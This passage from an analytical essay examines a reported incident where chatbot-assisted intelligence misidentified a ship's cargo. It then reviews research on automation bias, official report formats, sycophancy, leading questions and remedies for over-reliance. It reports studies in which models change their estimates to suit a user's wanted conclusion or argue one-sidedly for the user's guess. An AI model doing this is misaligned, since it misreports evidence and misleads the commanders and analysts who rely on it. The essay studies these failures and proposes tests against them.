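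The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command didn't respond to CNN. Infobae's *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026) reports that, hours after the story appeared, an unnamed Pentagon official told the news agency Europa Press that the department was committed to rigorously verifying all its intelligence. The official declined to discuss specific reports or alleged plans, and so neither confirmed nor denied the incident. Beijing had not yet commented. Two days later, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quoted a Chinese academic on the danger of putting speed before verification.

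Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have since asked for inspectors general to investigate both this incident and the Minab strike, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter relies on public reports, so it adds political weight to CNN's account without confirming it.

### Trusting a machine and trusting an institution

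Keating writes that the incident would appear to be a textbook example of automation bias. He connects automation bias with a pattern in which automation reduces total errors while people cause a growing share of those that remain. But that pattern can arise without anyone trusting a machine too much. Suppose faulty equipment causes 80 errors a year in a headquarters and people cause 20. If automation cuts the equipment errors to 10, the human share rises from 20 to 67 percent, although people make as many mistakes as before.

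Keating also describes automation bias as excessive trust in automated information, and the analyst may well have shown it. If the analyst knew that chatbots make such mistakes and still accepted the answer without opening the manifest, the analyst gave the answer too much weight. An analyst who expected an illicit cargo might instead have shown confirmation bias. The analyst might also have had doubts but sent the report anyway because a superior wanted it quickly.

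Ynet reports that intelligence officials told CNN that AI is adding to the pressure on analysts to publish fast, and that younger analysts may trust the tools too readily. These concerns are about the workforce in general, not this analyst. TechRadar notes that it isn't clear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced a mistake.

The people who received the report treated it as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Officials discovered only later that AI had helped produce it, so at least some readers probably hadn't known. Those who didn't know can't have been giving the AI too much weight. They trusted Special Operations Command, and presumably assumed that somebody there had compared the report with the manifest.

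Training in how chatbots fail might have helped the analyst, but it would have done little for an officer who saw no sign that a chatbot had been used. That officer needed to know who had read the manifest, or to have a way to read it. If an armed force attributes the whole incident to automation bias, it could train every officer to distrust AI and still leave those who receive such reports no better protected.

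The readers might have reacted differently if they had known about the AI. If American officers are as sceptical of AI-based intelligence as the British officials in the exercise by Hughes and colleagues, the analyst's second use of AI caused harm by making the report look like all the others.

People misplaced their trust in institutions long before chatbots existed. The mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, for example, was an official document written by people. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the data's origin.

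The officers may also not have trusted the report very much. They could sensibly have prepared for the operation while colleagues checked the cargo, so their preparations are weak evidence that they believed it. If an unnecessary alert does 1 unit of harm and being too late to stop a real shipment does 19, then by the error-cost formula from the farm case, a 5 percent chance that the report is right justifies launching aircraft. Boarding a Chinese ship is far more dangerous, so it might require a 90 percent chance.

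The check reportedly came only shortly before the boarding, which is the better evidence of too much trust. But none of these accounts dates the report, so it could have gone unquestioned for weeks or for a few hours.

### What an official format is evidence of

Before language models, the writer of a standard intelligence report had to describe the sources, choose a confidence level and explain the reasoning. Even faking this convincingly took much of the reading an honest report required, so the format was some evidence that the writer had done the work. It did not prove that the work was good, and the database entry behind the Minab strike, for example, was official but had been out of date for years.

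A model makes it much easier to produce a document that looks official. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promoted GenAI.mil at its launch as able to "format documents", among other things, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. It isn't known whether the ship analyst used GenAI.mil. It is reasonable to ask a model to format a document, but a problem arises when readers draw the same conclusion from the format as they did before models could produce it.

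Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 reports in its standard format. People have checked 900 of them, and 2 percent of those are wrong. The other 100 are unchecked, and 20 percent of those are wrong, which makes 38 wrong reports in total. If models make drafting so easy that half of the 1,000 go out unchecked, and the error rates stay the same, 110 reports will be wrong. Each report still looks the same, so a reader who relies on past experience will underestimate the risk by almost two-thirds.

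If readers eventually notice and trust every report less, they may also discount the 490 that people checked and got right. In their letter, the senators raise a similar concern that such failures could undermine confidence in American intelligence among the public and foreign partners.

Models may not imitate the format perfectly. A careful reader could look for weak source descriptions, which Borek and Marcotte found in text from Gemini and Copilot. But a commander in a hurry may read only the main judgement, and newer models may write more convincing source descriptions without having better sources.

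The layout was also only one reason to believe the ship report, which came from a military command through the military's own distribution system. If a stranger had emailed the same text in the same layout, probably no one would have launched aircraft. The case therefore can't show how much of the readers' trust came from the format and how much from the sender. To separate the two, researchers have to change the wording or layout and keep everything else the same.

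### Experiments on wording

Some of this evidence comes from experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024), which varied how sure a model sounded and how long its explanations were, then measured how confident readers were in its answers. The models included GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which are now very old, but the experiments were about readers, and the results for uncertainty held across models and types of question.

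People had the least confidence in answers whose explanations included "I am not sure", more in those with "I am somewhat sure", and the most in those that expressed high confidence. The evidence for each difference was strong, with a Bayes factor above 100 in all three experiments. This means the data were more than 100 times as likely if the wording had an effect as if it had none.

Longer explanations also raised confidence, but they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. That distinction matters because greater confidence isn't always a mistake. These invented figures show how confident readers might be in a model's right and wrong answers:

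| Explanation | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Longer, but no more informative | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Longer and more informative | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

Steyvers and colleagues found the pattern in the second row. A reader in that position is more willing to act on every answer, including wrong ones. Persona prompts could have a similar effect in an office because they tend to make answers longer.

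*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) studied conversations between people and a language model. Differences in the model's language and explanations helped account for changes in people's confidence, beyond what demographic factors explained. Expressing confusion or asking for help was associated with larger gains in confidence among people who showed more insight in the conversation, and with smaller gains or losses among those who showed less. These associations don't show that asking for help caused the change. They also apply less to an official report, because its reader usually has no conversation with the model that helped write it.

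Neither study tested an official layout or professional jargon on people who read intelligence for a living. Any claim that official format, jargon or fluent prose raises trust is therefore an inference from these results. In the closest military evidence, the West Point cadets were more willing to follow an adviser described as extensively tested, although it was no more accurate. An official layout may have a similar effect if readers assume that someone has already checked the content. But they aren't explicitly told this, as the cadets were, so the effect could be smaller.

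The results for expressed uncertainty also suggest that an official format may not always increase trust. Directive 203 requires analysts to explain their uncertainty, but no such rule applies to chat messages. A formatted report marked "low confidence" might therefore make readers more careful than an unhedged message would. This helps only if the confidence level is based on the evidence. If a model writes "moderate confidence" because most of its examples did, readers will understand the term correctly but be misled about the strength of the evidence.

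### One false claim, sent two ways

Suppose the four vehicles at the farm were fuel trucks, but a chatbot has told an analyst that they were rocket launchers. The analyst could pass this on to a planning officer in a message:

> Chatbot thinks the 4 vehicles at the farm are rocket launchers.

Or the analyst could ask a model to put the same finding into a standard report:

> **Probable rocket launchers near the border**
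>
> Four vehicles observed at 05:40 were likely rocket launchers. Confidence in this judgement is moderate. The judgement is based on aerial imagery and human reporting.

The report contains no more evidence than the message that the vehicles were launchers. Its two sources are a hazy video and a villager of untested reliability who saw army trucks, but citing two sources makes the claim sound corroborated. The report also no longer mentions the chatbot. An officer who gets the message will probably write back to ask why the chatbot thinks so, while one who gets the report may put it straight into a plan, which another office may then cite.

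The report in this comparison is longer, mentions sources, is worded more confidently and does not show that it came from a chatbot. If officers trusted it more, nobody could tell which difference was responsible. A proper experiment would keep the facts, the wording of confidence and the sender the same, but show half of the officers plain paragraphs and the other half the official layout. A second comparison would keep the layout the same and change the sender. Some of the claims would have to be true, so that researchers could see whether the format raised confidence in everything or helped readers identify the sound reports.

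The officers' estimates wouldn't reveal why they believed a report, but interviews could help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) asked people to think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer factual questions, and to explain what would make them more confident. Similar interviews could show whether an officer is trusting the institution ("the analysts will have checked that") or the machine ("the imagery software is usually right").

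### What the format does well

Abandoning official formats would have drawbacks too. An officer who reads dozens of reports a day can quickly find the location, the main judgement and the level of confidence because they are always in the same place. The Pentagon official who spoke to Europa Press said the American military assesses hundreds of potential threats every day. Nobody could trace every claim in that many reports back to its source, so senior officials have to rely on their colleagues' checks. A standard format is a reasonable way to share the work of checking, as long as the checks really happen.

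Having a model do the formatting could even improve the checking, because analysts could spend the time saved reading the sources. The World Cup task force's agent reportedly saves about 18 minutes per short report. In the ship case, the false claim came from the analyst's first use of AI, before any formatting. If someone had checked the chatbot's answer against the manifest before the analyst used AI to format it, the formatting would probably have done no harm.

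A required source field can also reveal a missing source that a chat message would hide. An analyst who has to name the document that identifies a ship's cargo may notice that only a chatbot has identified it. An empty field gives a supervisor a reason to stop the report. But a model can fill a field such as "basis for judgement" with plausible words like "multiple intelligence sources", which hides the problem again. It is better to ask for the manifest's record number and the name of the person who read it. A model can make those up too, but a colleague can look up the record or phone the person before anyone boards the ship.

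## When the system accepts the user's framing

Framing means the assumptions, categories and suspected answer built into how someone asks a question. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot which nuclear components a ship is carrying. The analyst is assuming that there are some, and a model that accepts this assumption will try to list them. A colleague who looks up a record number may find that a claim is false, but not that it began as the analyst's own guess.

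### Vocabulary, assumptions and suspected answers

A system can fit in with its user in three ways, which people easily confuse:

| What the system does | Example from the farm case | When it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the institution's vocabulary | It writes "likely" where a chat message would say "I reckon" | The word has its official meaning and the evidence supports it |
| Accepts an assumption in the question | Asked "When will the launchers return?", it estimates a time | The assumption is true, or the user has openly set it for planning |
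| Agrees with the user's suspected answer | Told "I think they were launchers", it replies that they probably were | It would have said the same to someone who suspected fuel trucks |

An accepted assumption is easy to overlook because everything in the answer can follow correctly from it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a hypothetical staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter Russia. In asking this, the officer assumes the movements are a threat. If they were a routine exercise, the model could list sound deterrent options when the officer should first have asked whether there was a threat.

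Sycophancy can arise when a user reveals the answer they suspect. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for it: the user gives a cue that invites agreement, the response moves towards the cue, and the model sacrifices independent judgement in doing so. Politeness isn't sycophancy, and neither is agreement that the evidence supports. The third condition is hard to judge from a single answer, because a model that has weighed the evidence can write the same sentence as one that would have agreed with anything. Repeating the question with the opposite cue can reveal the difference.

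Researchers measure sycophancy in different ways, however. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, so percentages from different studies can't be compared directly.

### Why models go along with the user

A model continues whatever text it receives, and the natural continuation of "When will the launchers return?" is a time. That text includes the model's own earlier answers. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how these answers affect later ones. It uses pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the model's first answer was yes or no, so any difference in the next answer must come from that word.

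Many researchers blame sycophancy on training that rewards users' approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that such training explains only part of it. The study tested 13 versions of small open models, from base models, which had learned only to predict text, to finished assistants. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

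They measured how far the user's remark shifted the model's odds, as well as whether its answer changed. Suppose a model favours the correct answer over a wrong one by 8 to 1, and the remark cuts this to 2 to 1. The answer stays the same, but a model that started at 3 to 1 would have switched if its odds had also been divided by four. Counting changed answers therefore mixes up how strongly a remark influences a model with how strongly the model favoured its original answer, which may be why earlier studies disagreed about where sycophancy comes from.

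Every base model already moved towards a claim in the prompt, and moved further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. Post-training added a separate tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects. Base models largely kept their answers after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every finished assistant gave way more often than its base model. When the objection named another answer, most of the assistants gave up firmly held answers nearly as readily as loosely held ones. That looks more like compliance than a response to evidence. The models tested were small, however, and frontier models may behave differently.

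Retrieval can return the institution's past views. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites research showing that people often search for "caffeine health risks" when they want to know caffeine's effects in general, and don't notice that this skews the results. In an agency's files, a search for "launchers near the border" will favour old reports that used those words. If the agency has suspected launchers there for years, the model receives that suspicion as background. Training can have a similar effect. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that if developers reward a system for decisions that fit existing doctrine, it may perform poorly against an enemy who uses irregular tactics.

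A persona prompt can make a model's answers reflect the outlook it associates with the role. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) calls this self-sycophancy. When models played supporters of a political party, their answers followed a stereotype of those supporters instead of the briefing the models had received. A model playing "a senior military planner" might likewise favour the options it expects planners to favour, regardless of what is in the file.

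### How a suspicion comes back as support

These mechanisms can reinforce each other in a loop:

1. An analyst who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the vehicles were launchers asks for the evidence that they were.
2. The search returns passages about launchers, including an old assessment by the analyst's own office.
3. The model writes a professional paragraph concluding that the activity is "consistent with rocket launchers". It is equally consistent with fuel trucks.
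4. The analyst counts the paragraph as new support and asks what kind of launchers they were.
5. The office files the report, and the next search returns it.

Suppose the analyst treats each of three passages as twice as likely to exist if the vehicles were launchers. Starting from odds of 1 to 3:

(1/3) × 2 × 2 × 2 ≈ 2.7

That is a probability of about 73 percent. But if the system would have found three such passages whatever the vehicles were, the passages are not evidence either way, and the probability is still 25 percent.

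Batista and Griffiths show that this can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Someone who has seen evidence *d₀* and then receives a new example *d₁* should update their belief in a hypothesis *h* by Bayes' rule:

*p*(*h* | *d₀*, *d₁*) ∝ *p*(*d₁* | *h*) × *p*(*h* | *d₀*)

This works if the example is a fair sample of the world. If the chatbot instead picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis, the average belief across many users stays the same, but each user grows more certain of their own hypothesis. The user's only mistake is misunderstanding how the system chose the evidence.

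In an experiment testing this, 557 people had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, people stated their guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied the later examples. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" and then saw 8-10-12 would feel encouraged but be no closer to the rule.

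| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| GPT-5.1's normal behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

GPT-5.1, when not told to confirm people's guesses, had much the same effect as a chatbot that was told to. Random examples worked best, which suggests that a fair sample of the evidence can help more than a system that always argues the other side. The puzzle was abstract and took only a few minutes, so the percentages can't be applied to intelligence work. In the random group, 16 percent of people dropped out before their final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent in the group whose guesses were confirmed, which may have distorted the comparison slightly.

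Other evidence suggests that an agreeable chatbot can still be a useful adviser. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investments, stock-market forecasts and gifts of money. People said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for their leaning than against it.

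Yet people who used the chatbot moved away from their initial leanings. The gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with people who had no chatbot. On tasks with a right answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations and confidence by 0.14. A deliberately more sycophantic version moderated people's views less, but it did not push them measurably further towards their initial leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people further towards their leanings.

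The two experiments differ in what the chatbot could add. In the number puzzle, people needed an example that disproved their guess, and the chatbot rarely supplied one. In the economic decisions, even a one-sided answer could include a fact or an objection that the person hadn't considered. An analyst may get similar help with questions about how sanctions work or how armies usually deploy. Such help is less likely when the question is what was under the netting, because the model has only the same file as the analyst.

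### Leading questions

How much a model agrees depends heavily on small changes in wording. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models, some of them released in autumn 2026, on 20 personal decisions such as naming a cat or choosing between jobs. The study proposed each of the two options in turn, so that a model's own preference between them cancelled out:

| Wording | Effect on agreement |
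|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% agreement on average |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |
| "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" | 24 points higher than for the neutral question, and higher in 105 of the 106 models |

Many newer models agree less when a user adds "right?" but more when the user states the same preference in another way. GPT-5.6-Luna's agreement fell by 28 points with "right?" and rose by 48 with "I've settled on it". A test that uses only one leading phrase can miss sycophancy. A planner who writes "I've settled on the southern road. Is it the better choice?" is using the form that drew extra agreement from almost every model. The questions were mostly matters of taste with one-word answers, though, and a user who adds "maybe?" could be asking only whether Luna might be better.

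Leading questions also affect models' answers when there is a correct answer. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on differently worded questions about the same facts, using cases from law, medicine and finance. In one example, a model answered yes to both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" On yes-or-no questions, the models averaged 52 to 61 percent correct. When a case counted only if the model answered every wording in a matched set correctly, the scores fell to between 1 and 8 percent.

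That drop sounds worse than it is. Each set had at least 30 wordings, and a model that answered each one correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 30 right only about 21 percent of the time. The models were also close to guessing on the individual questions, so framing wasn't their only weakness.

On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 28 to 61 percent, depending on the model, when the question named a wrong answer ("Is the answer A?"). It was 67 to 85 percent when the question stayed open but came with a reason that pointed to a wrong answer. "What were the vehicles?" is therefore probably a safer question than "Were they launchers?", even if the analyst mentions the same suspicious detail in both.

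The strength of a user's assumption also affects accuracy. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, the base model for EdgeRunner's military system, at five levels of presupposition. With reasoning switched off, accuracy on one set of claims fell from 73 percent at the lowest level to 16 percent at the highest. With medium reasoning, it fell from 79 to 30 percent. EdgeRunner's further training may have changed this, so the company would have to test its own version.

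*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning generally reduced sycophancy, but that some models built coherent-looking, one-sided arguments for the answer the user had suggested. Such an argument could mislead a reviewer who judges an assessment by how well it is argued more easily than a bare "yes" would.

### Wanted conclusions and nuclear crises

Analysts and their superiors sometimes want a particular conclusion. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) had 14 models analyse invented data on hospital prices, with a built-in rise after a merger. They used the same data with three prompts. One asked the model to determine the merger's effect, another said the user wanted to show that prices rose, and the third said the user wanted to show that they did not. Allen and Peterson then repeated the test with the data relabelled as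 shop revenue and found the same overall pattern.

The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt often changed their estimates most under pressure from the user. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects when the user wanted to show no rise. Newer versions have since replaced these models, but the result is a reason not to choose an analytical tool on accuracy alone.

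The apparent trade-off between accuracy and stability is less certain. Allen and Peterson measured stability by the share of its neutral estimate that a model gave up under pressure. A weak model that finds little or no effect has little to give up, so it can look stable. The prompts also told the models to "show" a result, which some may have treated as a request to argue for it. That would be reasonable if the answer were labelled as advocacy, but it would mislead a minister who took it for analysis.

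The closest test on national security is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind the 2025 foreign-policy benchmark. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. Each crisis scenario was posed with and without added sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. With the added sentences, the share of answers choosing nuclear threats or use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change.

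These rises aren't necessarily errors. A threat to a state's survival is a fact about the crisis as well as a way of describing it, and it could justify a stronger response. The variation between answers to identical prompts is harder to defend. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases, and in 24 percent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. Sudden escalation with no predictable pattern had already occurred in early crisis simulations. The models used in those simulations are obsolete, but newer ones are evidently still inconsistent.

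### A framing test without an answer key

An office can test for framing effects without knowing the right answers. It selects 100 past cases with a yes-or-no question, such as "Were the vehicles launchers?", and gives each one to the model twice with the same record. The office begins one version by stating that the duty officer suspects launchers, and the other by stating that the duty officer suspects harmless trucks. Because the question is the same, a general tendency to answer yes would affect both versions equally.

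Suppose the answer flips in 30 cases. The vehicles either were launchers or were not, so one of the two answers in each case must be wrong. At least 30 of the 200 answers are therefore wrong, an error rate of at least 15 percent.

The other 70 cases could be right both times or wrong both times. If all 70 were wrong, there would be 170 wrong answers, or 85 percent. In general, if a share *f* of the cases flips, the error rate lies between *f*/2 and 1 − *f*/2. The table shows how little consistency proves:

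| Model | Flips | Right both times | Wrong both times | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to framing, otherwise accurate | 30 | 70 | 0 | 15% |
| Sensitive to framing, otherwise always wrong | 30 | 0 | 70 | 85% |
| Always answers "launchers", when 40 of the 100 cases were launchers | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60% |

A low flip rate means only that the suggested answer rarely changed the model's answer. A model that always gives the same answer never flips, so it gets a perfect score on the framing test, but it is still wrong in most cases.

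The test is especially useful for ambiguous sightings that nobody ever resolved, because a test with an answer key has to leave them out. It works differently for "Should we strike?", because that answer depends on values as well as facts. A flip would still show that a remark with no new evidence had changed the advice, but not which answer was wrong.

The 15 percent minimum holds whatever caused the flips, but some may come from chance. The office can estimate how many by running the same version twice. If 12 answers change with identical wording and 30 change with opposing wording, framing probably accounts for about 18 of the flips. The test also used leading prompts, so the model may do better with neutral ones.

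Counting flips also misses smaller shifts. A model might raise its estimated chance of launchers from 8 to 15 percent because the duty officer suspects them. Its yes-or-no answer would still be no, but the new estimate would cross the commander's 10 percent threshold for moving the fuel. Asking for a probability under each framing would reveal the change.

### Serving a commander's intent

A commander's intent is a short statement of what an operation is for and what the situation should be when it ends. Staffs plan within it, and there are good reasons for an AI system to do the same. If the intent is to keep a fuel depot working until Friday, repeated output about whether the depot is worth keeping wastes the planners' time and might lead them to stop reading the system's warnings, including important ones.

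Systems can also dispute premises badly. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that checking a question's assumptions poorly makes a model worse at ordinary question answering. Parikh's results point to a related danger, since a model that agrees less because someone wrote "right?" is reacting to the wording rather than judging the claim independently.

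Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to measure how faithfully AI systems follow operators' intent. They also list sycophancy as a way these systems can fail, for example by playing down expected civilian harm because an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. A system can follow intent and still avoid sycophancy if intent covers the commander's goals but not the commander's factual beliefs.

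The commander's purpose can properly change which options the system drafts, which questions it answers first and how much risk is acceptable in a plan. That purpose can't change the chance that the vehicles were launchers, or the number of people in the farmhouse. Allen and Peterson make a similar distinction for analysts. A helpful model may present a result charitably or suggest another analysis, but its estimate should stay the same.

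Orders often contain a belief as well as a goal. "Destroy the launchers at the farm before they fire" assumes that launchers are there. If the vehicles at the farm have only a 30 percent chance of being launchers, a useful system would draft the options and state that probability once, where the commander will see it. Repeating it in every paragraph would be a nuisance, but omitting it would imply that the belief is correct.

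The system should raise a doubt if it could change the decision. A 30 percent chance is enough to justify moving the fuel, so disputing the word "launchers" there achieves little. A strike across the border requires 90 percent, so the same doubt should stop the operation. A commander can also tell the system to assume an attack from the north for planning purposes, and it should comply as long as the plan keeps calling this an assumption.

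The line is harder to draw when the commander has information that the system lacks. A commander who says that the vehicles were launchers may have just spoken to a pilot who saw them. It is sensible for the system to give that statement some weight, just as it can be sensible to trust a professor over someone who is usually wrong. But the system should record that its estimate rose because of what the commander said. Otherwise the commander may later read the higher figure as independent confirmation.

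In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that military academies should teach officers to challenge AI-assisted reasoning within mission command, a doctrine in which the commander sets the purpose and subordinates decide how to achieve it. On this view, challenging a false belief serves the commander's purpose, because a plan that depends on that belief is likely to fail.

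An office can test its system for this distinction by changing the stated purpose and keeping the facts the same. One prompt could say the commander wants to keep the depot open, and another that the commander wants to evacuate it. The system should recommend different options in each case but give the same estimate of the chance of launchers.

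## Procedures, design and rules against over-reliance

Testing can show that a system shifts its estimates to suit the user, but staff still have to work with that system or with another that has different faults. Most remedies for over-reliance therefore change how people use the output. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with a total of 19,774 participants. Eleven of the experiments were in healthcare and five were in defence. The experiments most often measured how many people agreed with wrong advice. A remedy that made people reject all advice would score perfectly on that measure, so a fair test also has to count the good advice people reject.

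### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest way to make sure an analyst forms an independent view is to hide the AI draft until the analyst has written down a judgement, which could be just a probability and the main reason for it.

It matters whether people see the AI's suggestion before or after making their own judgment. In experiments by Agudo and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti review, people assessing a defendant's guilt were more likely to go along with a wrong AI suggestion if they saw it before judging. But Cabitza and colleagues found that seeing the AI's answer first made radiologists and cardiologists more accurate, though it also made wrong AI answers more harmful. Some of those who judged first clung to their own answer when the AI's was different, and others came to trust the AI too much after its answer matched theirs. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues,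 described in *AI Consilium* (2026), found that doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its answer before or after making their own diagnosis. They did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either order.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, show that people can still misjudge an AI's answer after recording their own. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering, they saw a response with sources from CORA, a retrieval system built on a language model, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But they gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong, and did not adopt CORA's correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases where their own was wrong. No group saw CORA's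 answer first, so the study can't show whether answering first helped.

The physicians might have scored higher by accepting all of CORA's answers. CORA was correct on about 87.5 percent of the 192 questions for which the paper gives enough detail. But the questions came from public test sets that may have been in the model's training data, so its advantage could be smaller with real patients.

Judging the material before seeing the software's output takes time, and it suits some tasks better than others. An analyst can easily watch a short video before reading the software's label, but judging 300 reports before seeing a summary of them would mean doing the reading that the summary was supposed to save.

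### Prompts that force a pause

People may also accept advice without thinking about it. Designers try to interrupt this with cognitive forcing, which makes users do something, such as wait or answer a question, before they can continue.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an early trial in which 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to wait for the AI's advice, some had to ask for it, and some had to decide before seeing it. These methods reduced agreement with wrong advice more than simple explanations did, and people did about as well when the advice was right. But participants liked and trusted these methods less, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most.

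Later results are weaker. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five office tasks, three of which had planted errors. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

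The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the "what if" group the most. The abstract presents the assumptions prompt as the most effective at reducing over-reliance, but neither prompt differed significantly from having no prompt. A further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants suggests that the assumptions prompt made feedback less accurate. But that analysis also reverses which tasks were hardest, so the researchers may have mixed up the codes for right and wrong answers. It is therefore unclear whether the assumptions prompt helped. Participants found the "what if" prompt more helpful, although it had the worst results, so staff preference alone is a poor basis for choosing a prompt.

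### Displayed uncertainty

Some readers trust every answer equally. A tool can help them by showing a confidence level for each answer, but only if the level is lower for answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are wrong, and the tool marks 200 as doubtful. If those 200 include 40 of the wrong ones, staff can review 80% of the errors by checking 20% of the reports. If the tool marks reports at random, the 200 will include only about 10 errors, and the other 40 or so will be in unmarked reports, which readers will now trust more.

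Trials offer little evidence that this remedy works on its own. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, displaying uncertainty was one of the simple methods that did worse than cognitive forcing. Romeo and Conti also describe a study in which 160 students managed simulated uncrewed vehicles with an automated adviser. Feedback intended to help them calibrate their trust in the adviser didn't work.

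### Explanations and citations

Explanations often make an AI system's wrong advice more convincing, although they are meant to help users spot bad reasoning. Romeo and Conti review a study of 92 radiologists in which heatmaps showing which parts of an image had influenced the AI improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the heatmaps tended to encourage over-diagnosis. In other studies, very simple explanations misled psychiatrists most, and complex ones overloaded people choosing job applicants.

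The effort of checking may explain some of these results. Across five experiments with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less work than solving the problem. For example, a link to the line in a ship's manifest that names the cargo lets a reader check the answer with little work. A reader given a page of reasoning about what the ship probably carries would need to redo most of the analysis to find the flaw.

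Citations are therefore more promising than reasoning, but they have a risk of their own. The physicians who used CORA rated whether each cited passage supported its answer before they made their final choice:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
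| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the citations seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians accepted good advice more often and resisted bad advice much less often. The gap in the bottom row is too large to be explained by chance, though the exact rates are uncertain with so few cases. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign citations at random. A physician who already doubted CORA's answer may have read its citations less generously, and some questions may have misled both CORA and the physician.

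Treating the citations as a clue was reasonable. CORA was right on 93 percent of the questions where most of the physicians thought the cited passages supported its answer, and on 66 percent of the others. But CORA had chosen those passages. An analyst in the same position needs to be able to open the whole document and search for evidence against the answer.

### Required alternatives

Requiring every assessment to consider another explanation is meant to stop people from settling on the first one. Doctors have used a similar rule, naming another possible diagnosis before accepting one. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which over-reliance fell when a system explained why it had preferred one option to a plausible alternative, because the comparison gave users something specific to disagree with.

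Those studies did not test written intelligence assessments. In an intelligence office, it matters who supplies the alternative. If the model writes three weak alternatives, an analyst can dismiss them all and feel thorough. The analyst could instead name the most serious alternative and have the system search for evidence in its favour. This requires a second search and some reading, and it may make a well-supported judgement look more doubtful than it is.

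### Marks on machine-written text

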